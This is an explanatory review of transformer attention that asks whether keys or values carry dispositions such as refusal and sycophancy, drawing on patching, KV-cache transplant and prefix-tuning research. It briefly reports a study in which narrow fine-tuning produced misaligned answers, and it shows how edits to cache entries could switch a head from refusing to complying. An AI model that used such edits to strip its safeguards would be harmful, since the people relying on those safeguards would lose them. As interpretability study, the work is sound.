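# Whether attention keys or values carry a language model's behavioural dispositions

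## What queries, keys and values do in attention

Attention is how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models, moves information from one part of a text to another. For every word or word fragment, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which earlier words the network reads and how strongly, which researchers call routing. Values determine what information it takes from them. Models keep the keys and values in memory while they write, and researchers with access to that memory can copy, edit or swap them. This lets researchers investigate where in attention a behavioural disposition sits, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, agree with whatever the user believes, or keep up a persona. A common view is that the values carry the behaviour and the keys only route. Few experiments test that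 view directly, and interpreting them requires a fairly exact understanding of the three vectors.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, in which a small network processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each step "reads" from a token's vector by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights and "writes" by adding the result back in. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The model uses the final total at the last token to compute a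 score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next.

The feed-forward step handles each token separately, so one token can affect another token's vector only through attention. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the top of a conversation, can shape an answer a thousand tokens later only because attention carries information from it forward.

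An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, with 8 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They concatenated the heads' results and multiplied them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding each product to the residual stream independently. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the other heads in that layer.

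### The attention formula

Take a single head, and write $x_i$ for the residual vector of token $i$ at the point where the head reads it. The head has three learned matrices, and they give

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The query, key and value are all linear projections of the same vector, $x_i$, so each can draw on anything the lower layers have added to it. Each projection matrix keeps only part of that information, because it maps a vector of hundreds or thousands of dimensions down to one of perhaps 64 or 128.

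With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^\top$ is a table of scores, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up). The score is large when the two vectors point the same way. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, so larger heads tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would hamper training by leaving the softmax with tiny gradients, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power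 of each scaled score and divides by the total for the row. This gives positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are zero.

The head then multiplies the attention weights by $V$ to get a weighted average of the value vectors. For token $i$, it computes $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$. It adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream, where $W_O$ is the head's slice of the output matrix.

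A very small case shows all the parts. Suppose a head at the current token can read just two earlier tokens, A and B, and the scores after the division are 2 for A and 0 for B. The exponentials are $e^2 \approx 7.389$ and $e^0 = 1$, with a total of 8.389, so A gets a weight of 0.881 and B a weight of 0.119. Let A's value be $(1,0)$ and B's value $(0,1)$, and suppose that later layers treat the first number as a push towards complying with a request and the second as a push towards refusing it. The head's output is

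$$0.881 \times (1,0) + 0.119 \times (0,1) = (0.881,\ 0.119),$$

which is mostly "comply". Somebody who wanted more "refuse" could change the keys, and through them the weights, or could change the values that the weights average. Real value vectors have dozens of dimensions and none of them comes with a label.

### Two circuits in one head

When the definitions of $q$, $k$ and $v$ are substituted into the formula, a head's four matrices appear only in pairs. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ (before scaling) is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, and token $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to token $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit. The query-key circuit maps two residual vectors to a number, while the output-value circuit maps one residual vector to the vector that the head adds to token $i$ after weighting it by $A_{ij}$.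 They describe which tokens a head reads as "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes the result.

An error in their one-layer models illustrates this split. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The query-key circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the output-value circuit then boosts "mind" and "bay" together, because its output for "keep" cannot depend on which word is attending.

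To justify analysing the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model twice, recording every attention pattern in the first run and holding those patterns fixed in the second. In the second run, their toy models become linear functions of the input tokens, and only the effect of the output-value circuits remains.

Keys and values have separate roles inside a head, but this separation weakens across layers. Each head's output is added to the residual vector, from which heads in later layers compute their own queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues call these three effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Changing a value in an early layer can therefore change where heads in a later layer attend. Their models had at most two layers and no feed-forward steps, so their linear description of the whole network does not carry over to large models, although their algebra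 for a single standard head does.

### The KV cache, and heads that share it

To compute attention for a new token, a model needs that token's query and the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but not their queries. Models therefore store the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache and reuse them at each step. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, note that an operator can also compute the entries for a fixed system prompt once and reuse them across many requests. Later tokens attend to the cached entries but do not change them at any layer.

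The cache is a good place to intervene. The model picks the first token of its answer from the residual stream of the last prompt token. After that, the prompt can influence the answer only through its cached keys and values and the tokens the model has already written.

The cache also takes up a lot of memory. With $H$ heads of width $d_h$ and a text of $T$ tokens, each layer stores $2THd_h$ numbers, according to *Grouped Value Attention* (2026). *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) let all heads in a layer keep their own queries but share a single set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache by a factor of $H$ but lowers quality somewhat. *GQA* (2023) proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) gives typical figures for models that handle both images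 and text. In one built on Llama 3, 32 query heads share 8 pairs of key and value heads, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 share 4.

In the Qwen model, seven query heads share each cached key and value, so an experiment that replaces one affects the whole group. Replacing a key changes what all seven heads match against, and replacing a value changes what they all read. The heads can still weight that value differently because their queries differ, and each writes its result through its own slice of the output matrix.

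### Why keys carry position and values usually do not

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order. The most common fix, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position embedding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. When the head takes the dot product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, only the difference between the two rotations survives:

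$$\frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between them. So the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where in the text they stand.

Values, unlike keys, are not rotated to encode position. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), for example, caches rotated keys and unrotated values. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, call the value pathway "position-blind" because two tokens with the same residual vector and the same attention weight contribute the same thing, however far away they are. A researcher who copies a cached key to a different position in another text must therefore correct its rotation, which is unnecessary for a copied value. Otherwise, the attention scores will be wrong for a reason unrelated to behaviour.

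Some models rotate the values as well. García-Castellanos and colleagues found that this gave modest gains in small models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger departure, a model whose attention merges the entries of several tokens into one vector and uses it as both key and value. The rotation then also applies to the values, and the model compensates by applying a reverse rotation to the output. It also adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's weights can sum to less than one, even to nearly zero. Because the cache holds no separate key and value to swap, testing which of the two carries a behaviour would require changing the vector in only one of its roles, during the attention computation.

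### Other things with the same names

In a claim such as "values carry refusal", "values" means attention's value vectors, which are unrelated to the moral values often discussed in writing about AI behaviour.

The terms "key" and "value" are also used for feed-forward layers, which makes them easy to confuse with the keys and values in attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that the feed-forward step works with keys and values too, and wrote it as $\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V$, where $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Each row of $K$ acts as a pattern detector, and the layer adds the corresponding row of $V$ when that detector activates. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 such pairs per layer, human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key in a sample of 160. One key in the top layer, for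 example, responded to text about television shows. The terminology is still used, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Feed-forward keys and values are weights. They are the same for every prompt, they are applied to each token separately, and no softmax normalises the key scores against each other. Attention keys and values are activations that the model computes for each token in its context, so a result about feed-forward keys and values is not evidence about attention keys and values.

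### Dispositions, capabilities and single answers

A behavioural disposition is a tendency that shows across many prompts. A capability is something a model can do when a task calls for it, such as turning a sentence into a formal parse. Loos and Eberle (2026) make this distinction in *KV-Cache Patching*, a study of three models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned (trained further) on 12 narrow tasks. They class sycophancy about geographical claims and emergent misalignment as dispositions. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training, here on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The capabilities include extracting records from text and converting Georgian spelling to phonemes. A separate class covers response conventions, such as always answering in German, and includes blanket refusal of harmless requests. By the broader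 definition above, habitual refusal is also a disposition.

A single answer is poor evidence of a model's behavioural dispositions. In one case Loos and Eberle report, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned completions 7.2% of the time, against 0.0% for the original, so most of its individual answers would look fine. Loos and Eberle sampled 20 completions for each of 43 to 150 prompts per task. They computed error bars over prompts because 20 answers to the same question tend to resemble each other and so aren't 20 independent observations. An experiment that tracks the next word after one prompt can show how a model retrieves a fact, but it can't show that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 7%.

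### Patching a behaviour in and patching it out

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's activations to zero. Mean ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for a network's activations. The documentation of the software library *reward-lens* (2026) warns that zeroing inherently pushes a model outside its normal range. A behaviour may then break simply because later layers receive unusual inputs.

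Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher also runs it on "The Louvre is in", pastes some of the activations from that run into the Colosseum run, and measures how far the answer moves towards "Paris". The run that supplies the activations is the donor, and the run that receives them is the recipient. The choice of donor determines what the experiment can detect. If the donor prompt were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the experiment would locate the language of the text instead of the landmark. In work on dispositions, the donor may be a run of a fine-tuned copy of the model, or of the same model under a different system prompt. If the pasted activations are cached keys, cached values or both, the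 experiment is a cache transplant.

The direction of pasting determines whether the experiment tests sufficiency or necessity. Suppose a model refuses in one run and complies in another. If pasting a component from the refusing run into the complying one produces a refusal, that component is sufficient for refusal in this setting. If pasting the complying run's component into the refusing run removes the refusal, the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and use logic gates to explain why.

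Suppose a refusal needs both a key that makes a head attend to a certain token and a value that pushes the model towards refusing once the head reads that token, as in an AND gate. Patching in the key or the value alone does nothing, but patching out either one destroys the refusal. A researcher who only patched in one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If two heads can each trigger the refusal unaided, as in an OR gate, patching in either works, but patching out either changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal. Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed.

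In another of their toy examples, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching in the neuron's output is enough to restore "Prize", even though the head is necessary, because the saved output already reflects what the head did. Cached values in a deep layer likewise contain the results of all the attention below them, including its routing, so a successful transplant of those values does not show that keys played no part in lower layers.

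*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and contrasting input could lead to different conclusions about the same model, though it tested only patching in. Loos and Eberle patch in both directions, and say that a fine-tuned model "relies on" its cache when others would call the cache necessary. A cache can be sufficient for a behaviour without the model relying on it, if the fine-tuned weights would produce the behaviour anyway as the model writes its answer.

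## What the attention equations imply about keys and values

The attention formula determines how editing a key or a value can change one head's output, which answers part of the question without an experiment. For a single reading token, the head's output is $r = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value of an earlier token $j$, $s_j$ is the reading token's scaled score with that token, and $a_j$ is the resulting attention weight.

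### Editing one value or one key

If somebody changes the value of token $j$ by $\Delta v_j$ and leaves the weights alone, only one term of the sum changes:

$$\Delta r = a_j\,\Delta v_j.$$

This is exact for changes of any size. In the earlier two-token example, A has a weight of 0.881 and the value $(1,0)$, "comply", while B has a weight of 0.119 and the value $(0,1)$, "refuse". Adding 1 to the second entry of A's value raises the head's push towards refusing by A's weight, 0.881. The same addition to B's value raises it by only 0.119.

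A key edit acts through the score. Changing a key by $\Delta k_j$ changes the score by $q^\top \Delta k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, so only the part of the edit that lies along the query has any effect. When $s_j$ rises, the softmax increases $a_j$ at a rate of $a_j(1-a_j)$ and decreases the weight of every other token $m$ at a rate of $a_m a_j$. Substituting these rates into the sum gives, for a small change in the score,

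$$\Delta r \approx a_j\,(v_j - r)\,\Delta s_j.$$

The output moves towards the value of the token whose score went up, and it moves further the more that value differs from the current output. Raising B's score by 0.1 should therefore add about 0.0105 to the "refuse" entry, and the exact figure is 0.0109. The approximation gets worse for larger edits, but however much $s_j$ rises, the output moves along the straight line from $r$ to $v_j$ and never passes $v_j$.

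Editing a key only changes how the head mixes the existing values. If A and B both hold $(1,0)$, every set of weights gives $(1,0)$, so no key edit can make this head output "refuse", though a value edit could. But if the two values differ, a key edit can change the output a great deal. Swapping the scores, so that A gets 0 and B gets 2, changes the output from $(0.881, 0.119)$ to $(0.119, 0.881)$. The head now mostly pushes towards refusing, even though the values are the same.

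In a single head, keys route and values supply content, but this doesn't establish which of them accounts for a difference in behaviour between two runs, because the runs may differ in what the values contain, in which values the head reads, or in both.

Keys and values also respond differently when the same edit is applied to every token. Adding a vector $c$ to every value shifts the output by $c$, because the attention weights sum to one. Adding the same vector to every cached key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the output doesn't change. A steering method that adds one vector to all the keys must therefore fail, and its failure would not show whether routing matters.

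### Splitting a full swap into three parts

Now suppose a researcher replaces both the weights and the values of a recipient run with those of a donor run, $a'_j$ and $v'_j$. The change in the head's output splits exactly into three sums:

$$r' - r = \underbrace{\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v_j}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\,(v'_j - v_j)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(v'_j - v_j)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

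The routing term is the effect of swapping only the weights, and the content term is the effect of swapping only the values. The interaction is the effect of the full swap minus the sum of those two terms.

Let the recipient be the original example, with weights $(0.881, 0.119)$ and one "comply" and one "refuse" value. Let the donor have weights $(0.119, 0.881)$ and the value $(0,1)$, "refuse", at both tokens. The four possible combinations give these outputs on the "refuse" entry:

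| Weights from | Values from | "Refuse" output | Change from recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | recipient | 0.119 | – |
| donor | recipient | 0.881 | +0.762 |
| recipient | donor | 1.000 | +0.881 |
| donor | donor | 1.000 | +0.881 |

Routing contributes +0.762, content +0.881 and the interaction −0.762, for a total of +0.881. The interaction is negative because once both tokens hold "refuse", it makes no difference which one the head reads.

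Swapping only the attention weights would reproduce 86% of the effect, and swapping only the values would reproduce 100%. Both figures would be correct, but they add up to 186%, so they can't be read as parts of a whole. The same caution applies to experiments that report separate percentages for queries, keys and values, as one study of sycophancy does.

The test can also be run in the opposite direction, starting from the donor run and restoring one component from the recipient. Restoring the recipient's weights leaves the output at 1.000, and restoring its values lowers the output to 0.881, which removes only 14% of the difference. Neither component is necessary here, although each is nearly or wholly sufficient. This single head therefore behaves like the OR gate described in the discussion of activation patching.

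The example becomes close to an AND gate if the two sets of weights stay the same but the recipient holds "comply" at both tokens, while the donor holds "comply" at A and "refuse" at B. The "refuse" output then rises from 0 to 0.881. Routing contributes none of this rise, content contributes 0.119, and the interaction contributes 0.762. A researcher who swapped routing and content separately would find only 14% of the effect in total, and might conclude that the behaviour sits elsewhere in the model.

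The Shapley value from game theory makes the shares add up to the total by giving each of the two components half of the interaction. In the first example, this assigns 0.381 to routing and 0.500 to content. But the equal split is a convention, and it hides the redundancy visible in the four separate outputs.

The decomposition also describes a head's output rather than the model's behaviour. If later layers produced a refusal whenever the "refuse" entry exceeded 0.5, then in the first example each swap alone would turn compliance into refusal every time, and the measured shares would both be 100%. Refusal rates and similar measures can therefore be much less additive than the underlying vectors.

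### Queries are half of routing

In the decomposition, the donor's attention weights depend on both its queries and its keys. A key transplant combines the donor's keys with the recipient's queries, so the resulting attention weights may match those of neither run.

Swapping only the keys can disrupt an attention pattern even when the donor and recipient runs share that pattern. Suppose queries and keys are one-dimensional, and for some token the recipient has a query of 2 and a key of 1, while the donor has a query of −2 and a key of −1. Both runs give the token an unscaled score of 2, so they could have identical attention patterns. Combining the donor's key with the recipient's query changes the score to −2. A researcher could mistake the resulting disruption for evidence that the keys had carried the behaviour.

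Swapping keys can also miss a difference in routing. If two runs differ only in the queries of their new tokens, they differ only in routing, yet swapping their keys changes nothing. Cache transplants can miss such differences because the KV cache does not store queries. To test routing as a whole, a researcher has to copy the queries and keys together, or copy the attention pattern.

### Keys and values come from the same vector

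A head computes a token's key and value from the same residual vector, so it is hard to tell which of them carries a disposition by looking for it in either one. Suppose a disposition to refuse appears in the residual stream as a direction $u$, so that a token's vector contains $c\,u$, with $c$ large when the model is inclined to refuse. The token's key then contains $c\,W_K u$ and its value contains $c\,W_V u$. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, can often recover $c$ from either. It fails only if the projection maps $u$ to zero or if other variation hides the signal. Decoding refusal from the values is therefore not evidence that the keys lack it.

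Decoding refusal from the keys does not show that attention uses it. For $c$ to affect the attention weights, some query must have a component along $W_K u$, and $c$ must differ between tokens, since equal shifts in the scores cancel in the softmax. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) observe in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* that much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores so low that the softmax gives them almost no weight.

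They therefore trained two sparse dictionaries, which describe activations as combinations of a few features, to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the queries and keys. They applied this to three layers of GPT-2 small, an old and very small model. Each layer had about 69 million possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. They could still reconstruct the patterns accurately with only 25,000 to 51,000 of these, less than 0.1% of the total. They caution that many of the remaining features were hard to interpret and that better training might change some of the findings.

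Wynrow and Sharkey found a query feature that was very often active and made heads attend to the marker that opens a text. They interpret this as a way to turn a head off. If A and B both hold $(1,0)$ in the toy example, adding a third token with the value $(0,0)$ and a score of 6 lowers the "comply" output from 1 to 0.02. So a change in routing can suppress a push that the values carry, even where it cannot produce the opposite push.

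More recent work on larger models finds features in the query-key space that people can recognise. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare queries and keys when a chosen feature matches between the two tokens and when it doesn't. They average the product $qk^\top$ in each condition and subtract one average from the other. The difference identifies the directions in which queries and keys align because of that feature.

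Lee and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, the prompt lists items from several categories and then asks about one category, and some heads attend to the matching items. In the heads they examined, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) corresponded to a single direction. They then took a token from the requested category and one from another category, and swapped the parts of their keys that lay in the space spanned by these five directions. Attention moved towards the wrong item much more than when they swapped random directions, although some of it did not move.

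In a second task, the prompt lists which of nine objects is in each box. One set of features corresponded to the order of the pairs and another to the identity of the object. Swapping either set moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it.

The method finds only features that a researcher thought to look for, and it can work poorly when several features share the same dimensions. It also leaves part of the attention scores unexplained. None of the features is a behavioural disposition. Still, the experiments show that keys contain information about a token's meaning, not just a position or an arbitrary address, and that changing this information changes which tokens the head attends to.

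A disposition usually has a condition as well as a response. Refusal, for example, is a tendency to decline requests that are dangerous. An attention head could use its queries and keys to match on whether a phrase is dangerous, then read a value that pushes towards refusing in the same way each time. The queries and keys would carry the condition and the value would carry the response, so neither would carry the whole disposition.

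### Editing a value during the prompt or afterwards

The algebra so far covers one layer. In a model with more layers, the effect of an edit also depends on when the researcher makes it.

Suppose the researcher changes the value of prompt token $j$ in an early layer while the model is still processing the prompt. Every later prompt token $i$ that attends to $j$ then receives an additional $A_{ij} W_O \Delta v_j$ in its residual vector. Leaving aside the feed-forward step and normalisation, a head in the next layer computes a different key for that token:

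$$\Delta k_i^{\text{next}} = W_K^{\text{next}}\, W_O\, A_{ij}\, \Delta v_j.$$

The next layer's queries and values change in the same way. An experiment that edits only one layer's values therefore also changes the next layer's keys. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition and point out that its effects are harder to summarise than those of V-composition, in which an early head changes only what a later head passes on, so the two behave like a single combined head. K-composition has no such simplification because it changes where the later head attends.

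If the researcher instead edits a cached value after the model has processed the prompt, the other cached entries don't change, and the edit directly affects only new tokens. It changes their residual vectors, and therefore their queries, keys and values in later layers, so it can still redirect attention. But it can't change attention among the prompt tokens, which the model has already computed.

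These experiments differ even if the edit is identical. The first measures everything that follows from the altered value, including changes in routing in later layers, while the second measures the altered value's effect on later tokens. Neither isolates content completely, which would require holding the attention patterns fixed in the later layers too.

The last token of the prompt falls between the two cases. Loos and Eberle transplant caches with and without it. When they leave it out, the recipient model processes that token itself, attending to the donor's cache, and adds its own key and value for the token before the answer starts.

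### What a learned prefix can and cannot change

Prefix-tuning is a training method that adds keys and values to a model without changing its weights. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) places learned vectors in front of the prompt at every layer, which worked significantly better than learning them only at the input. Later tokens can attend to the prefix as they would to a system prompt, so the method is a clean way to study how added context affects attention.

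Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out the answer for a single layer. A prefix of length one adds one term to the denominator of the softmax and leaves the numerators for all the other tokens unchanged. If the prefix gets a weight of $\alpha$ and has the value $v_s$, then

$$a_j^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,a_j, \qquad r^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, v_s + (1-\alpha)\, r.$$

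The prefix reduces the attention on every content token by the same proportion, so if the head attended to A more than seven times as strongly as to B, it still does. The output moves towards $v_s$, a vector that doesn't depend on the content. The prefix's key also matters because, together with the query, it determines $\alpha$.

In the two-token example, a prefix with a score of 2 and the value "refuse" gets a weight of 0.468. The head's output changes from $(0.881, 0.119)$ to about $(0.468, 0.532)$, so "refuse" now leads slightly. If the prefix's score is 5, the "refuse" component of the output rises to 0.953. The prefix thus shifts the head from compliance to refusal without changing its relative attention to A and B.

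A longer prefix allows the output to move in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of them, because the division of attention among the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs. They suspect that each learned vector's two roles, attracting attention through its key and setting a direction through its value, compete with each other. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can estimate a prefix's keys and values from fewer examples when both are derived from a shared structure. The findings are compatible, since the first concerns what a trained prefix ends up doing and the second concerns how much data the training needs.

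To test the practical consequences, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a learned prefix achieved 0%. Descending order required the head to attend to large digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it do so.

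The result was very different when the model already had the required skill. They trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without telling it which task each input called for. Without a prefix, it chose each task about a quarter of the time. With a learned prefix, it performed the intended task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In their explanation, the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel, and the prefix's value makes the following feed-forward step select one.

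A persona or a habit of refusing probably has more in common with the second experiment. A chat model can already refuse, agree or adopt a tone, so a prompt only has to select among these behaviours. Petrov and colleagues treat ordinary prompts as a special case of prefixes, so in the first layer, a system prompt can't change the relative attention that later tokens give to different parts of the user's message. In that layer, it can only attract attention to itself and pass on its own values.

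That restriction does not extend to deeper layers. Write $\mu$ for the prefix's value in the first layer, $\alpha_i$ for the weight token $i$ gives the prefix, and $t_i$ for what the first layer would have produced at token $i$ without it. If the output of the first layer goes straight into a second, the unscaled score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the second layer is

$$\begin{aligned}&\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu \\ &\quad+ \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j,\end{aligned}$$

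where $H = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the second layer. The last term is a scaled-down version of the original score. The third depends on the content of token $j$, so it can make the head prefer some tokens of the user's message over others. A value that the prefix supplied in one layer has changed the routing in the next. Fine-tuning can do more, because it can change $H$ itself and with it the way any query matches any key.

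Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, object that the single-layer result doesn't describe modern language models, where prefixes do change attention patterns. As direct evidence, they show only the final-layer attention of Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B on one example from each of two datasets, after removing the prefix tokens and rescaling the remaining attention weights. We would also expect a changed pattern in the final layer from the two-layer formula, so this evidence doesn't contradict the original derivation.

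Wang and colleagues also make a broader measurement, which shows that the Qwen model's internal representations drift further from the original as the prefix gets longer. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix tokens to 0.80 with 64. They treat this drift as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns. But a prefix would shift the representations through its values even if relative attention over the content never changed, so the measurement can't separate the effect of the values from a change in attention patterns.

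They use the same equation to explain why prefix-tuning performs weakly on large models. When the prefix is long compared with the input, $\alpha$ is large and the head loses information about the input. When the input is long, $\alpha$ is small and the prefix has little influence. This implies that a behavioural instruction at the top of a long conversation could lose its effect even if its values stayed unchanged, because attention is spread over more tokens. The model can counteract this by giving the instruction higher attention scores.

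It is less certain how far a prompt's limits extend in deep models. In the first version of the prefix paper, from October 2023, Petrov and colleagues claimed that prefixes cannot teach tasks that need new attention patterns, but in the April 2024 revision they wrote that prefixes "may not be able to". Their experiments with deeper toy models still suggest a limit. With a prefix, a 40-layer model reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, which combines two skills it had already learned, but only 1% on counting how often each element occurs. A four-layer model reached 92% accuracy on the counting task after a small update to its feed-forward weights, but 0% with a prefix that had the same number of parameters as the update.

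The same three researchers also published *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), whose title claims that, for at least some pretrained models, a suitable prompt can bring the output arbitrarily close to any function in a broad class. This can be true in principle even if training rarely finds such a prompt. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) derive limits on prompting differently, by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that updates on its prompt but can only draw on the range of tasks in its pretraining. On this view, no prompt is enough for some target tasks, which require changing the weights. Their argument does not depend on the separate roles of keys and values in attention.

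## Replacing keys or values separately in retrieval and prediction tasks

The algebra shows what keys and values can do in a head, but not how much a trained model relies on each. Researchers have tested this by replacing one and keeping the other. The experiments below measure whether a model can retrieve a fact, predict the next word or plan a list of answers. None measures refusal, sycophancy, a persona or any other disposition, so they are evidence about the mechanism and only indirectly about behaviour.

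### Loss and retrieval give different answers

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) wanted two existing models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to read documents far longer than their training allowed, which required knowing what the models use from distant tokens. In one test on Mistral-7B, with a single document of about 8,000 tokens, Oskin kept the real keys of distant tokens and replaced their values. A given query therefore still matched the same tokens but retrieved different values from them, although the altered values also changed the queries in later layers.

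The test measured loss, the average negative log of the probability the model gave the correct next token, in nats. With the real values, the loss was 1.919 nats, equivalent to a typical probability of about 15%. Setting the distant values to zero raised the loss by 0.82, which lowers that probability to about 6%. Replacing each value with a code for the token's identity, the same in every context, raised the loss by 0.44. Shuffling these codes, so that each token had a different token's code, raised the loss by 2.8 to 3.1 and lowered the typical probability to less than 1%.

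Shuffling the values did much more harm than zeroing them. When a value is zero, the head contributes less, and the model can still predict from the rest of the residual stream. A shuffled value pushes the prediction towards the wrong word.

Reducing the distant keys to token identity raised the loss by "almost nothing", although Oskin gives no figure. But the model could no longer retrieve a seven-digit code hidden in the document when asked for it by name. In a related test that may explain this, Oskin gave all the digits of a code the same key and left the values intact. Between 70% and 99% of the attention on distant tokens still landed on the right passage, but the model read none of 16 codes. The failure came from the keys, presumably because the model could not tell the digits apart.

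Other results in the same paper seem to reverse the ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, synthesized keys raised the loss by 0.386, while synthesized values raised it by only 0.017. The table also lists two more edits to the keys of Mistral-7B that kept only some of the pairs of numbers that rotary position embedding rotates.

| Replacement for distant tokens | Model for the loss figure | Rise in loss (nats) | Hidden codes read |
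|---|---|---|---|
| Values set to zero | Mistral-7B | 0.82 | – |
| Values reduced to token identity | Mistral-7B | 0.44 | – |
| Token-identity values shuffled | Mistral-7B | 2.8 to 3.1 | – |
| Keys cut to the 15 slowest-rotating pairs of 64 | Mistral-7B | 0.032 | 38 of 38 |
| Keys cut to the 15 fastest-rotating pairs of 64 | Mistral-7B | 6.85 | 0 of 30 |
| Keys synthesized outside the model | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0 of 16 |
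| Values synthesized outside the model | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.017 | 0 of 16 |

The synthesized figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because the two tests used different models and different replacements. In the Mistral test, Oskin stripped all context from the values or deliberately scrambled them. The synthesized vectors were attempts to imitate the real ones, and for the keys, a fitted map predicted every layer's key from a single vector taken at layer 8. The size of the loss depends on both how bad the substitute is and which vector it replaces, so these numbers don't establish a general ranking of keys against values.

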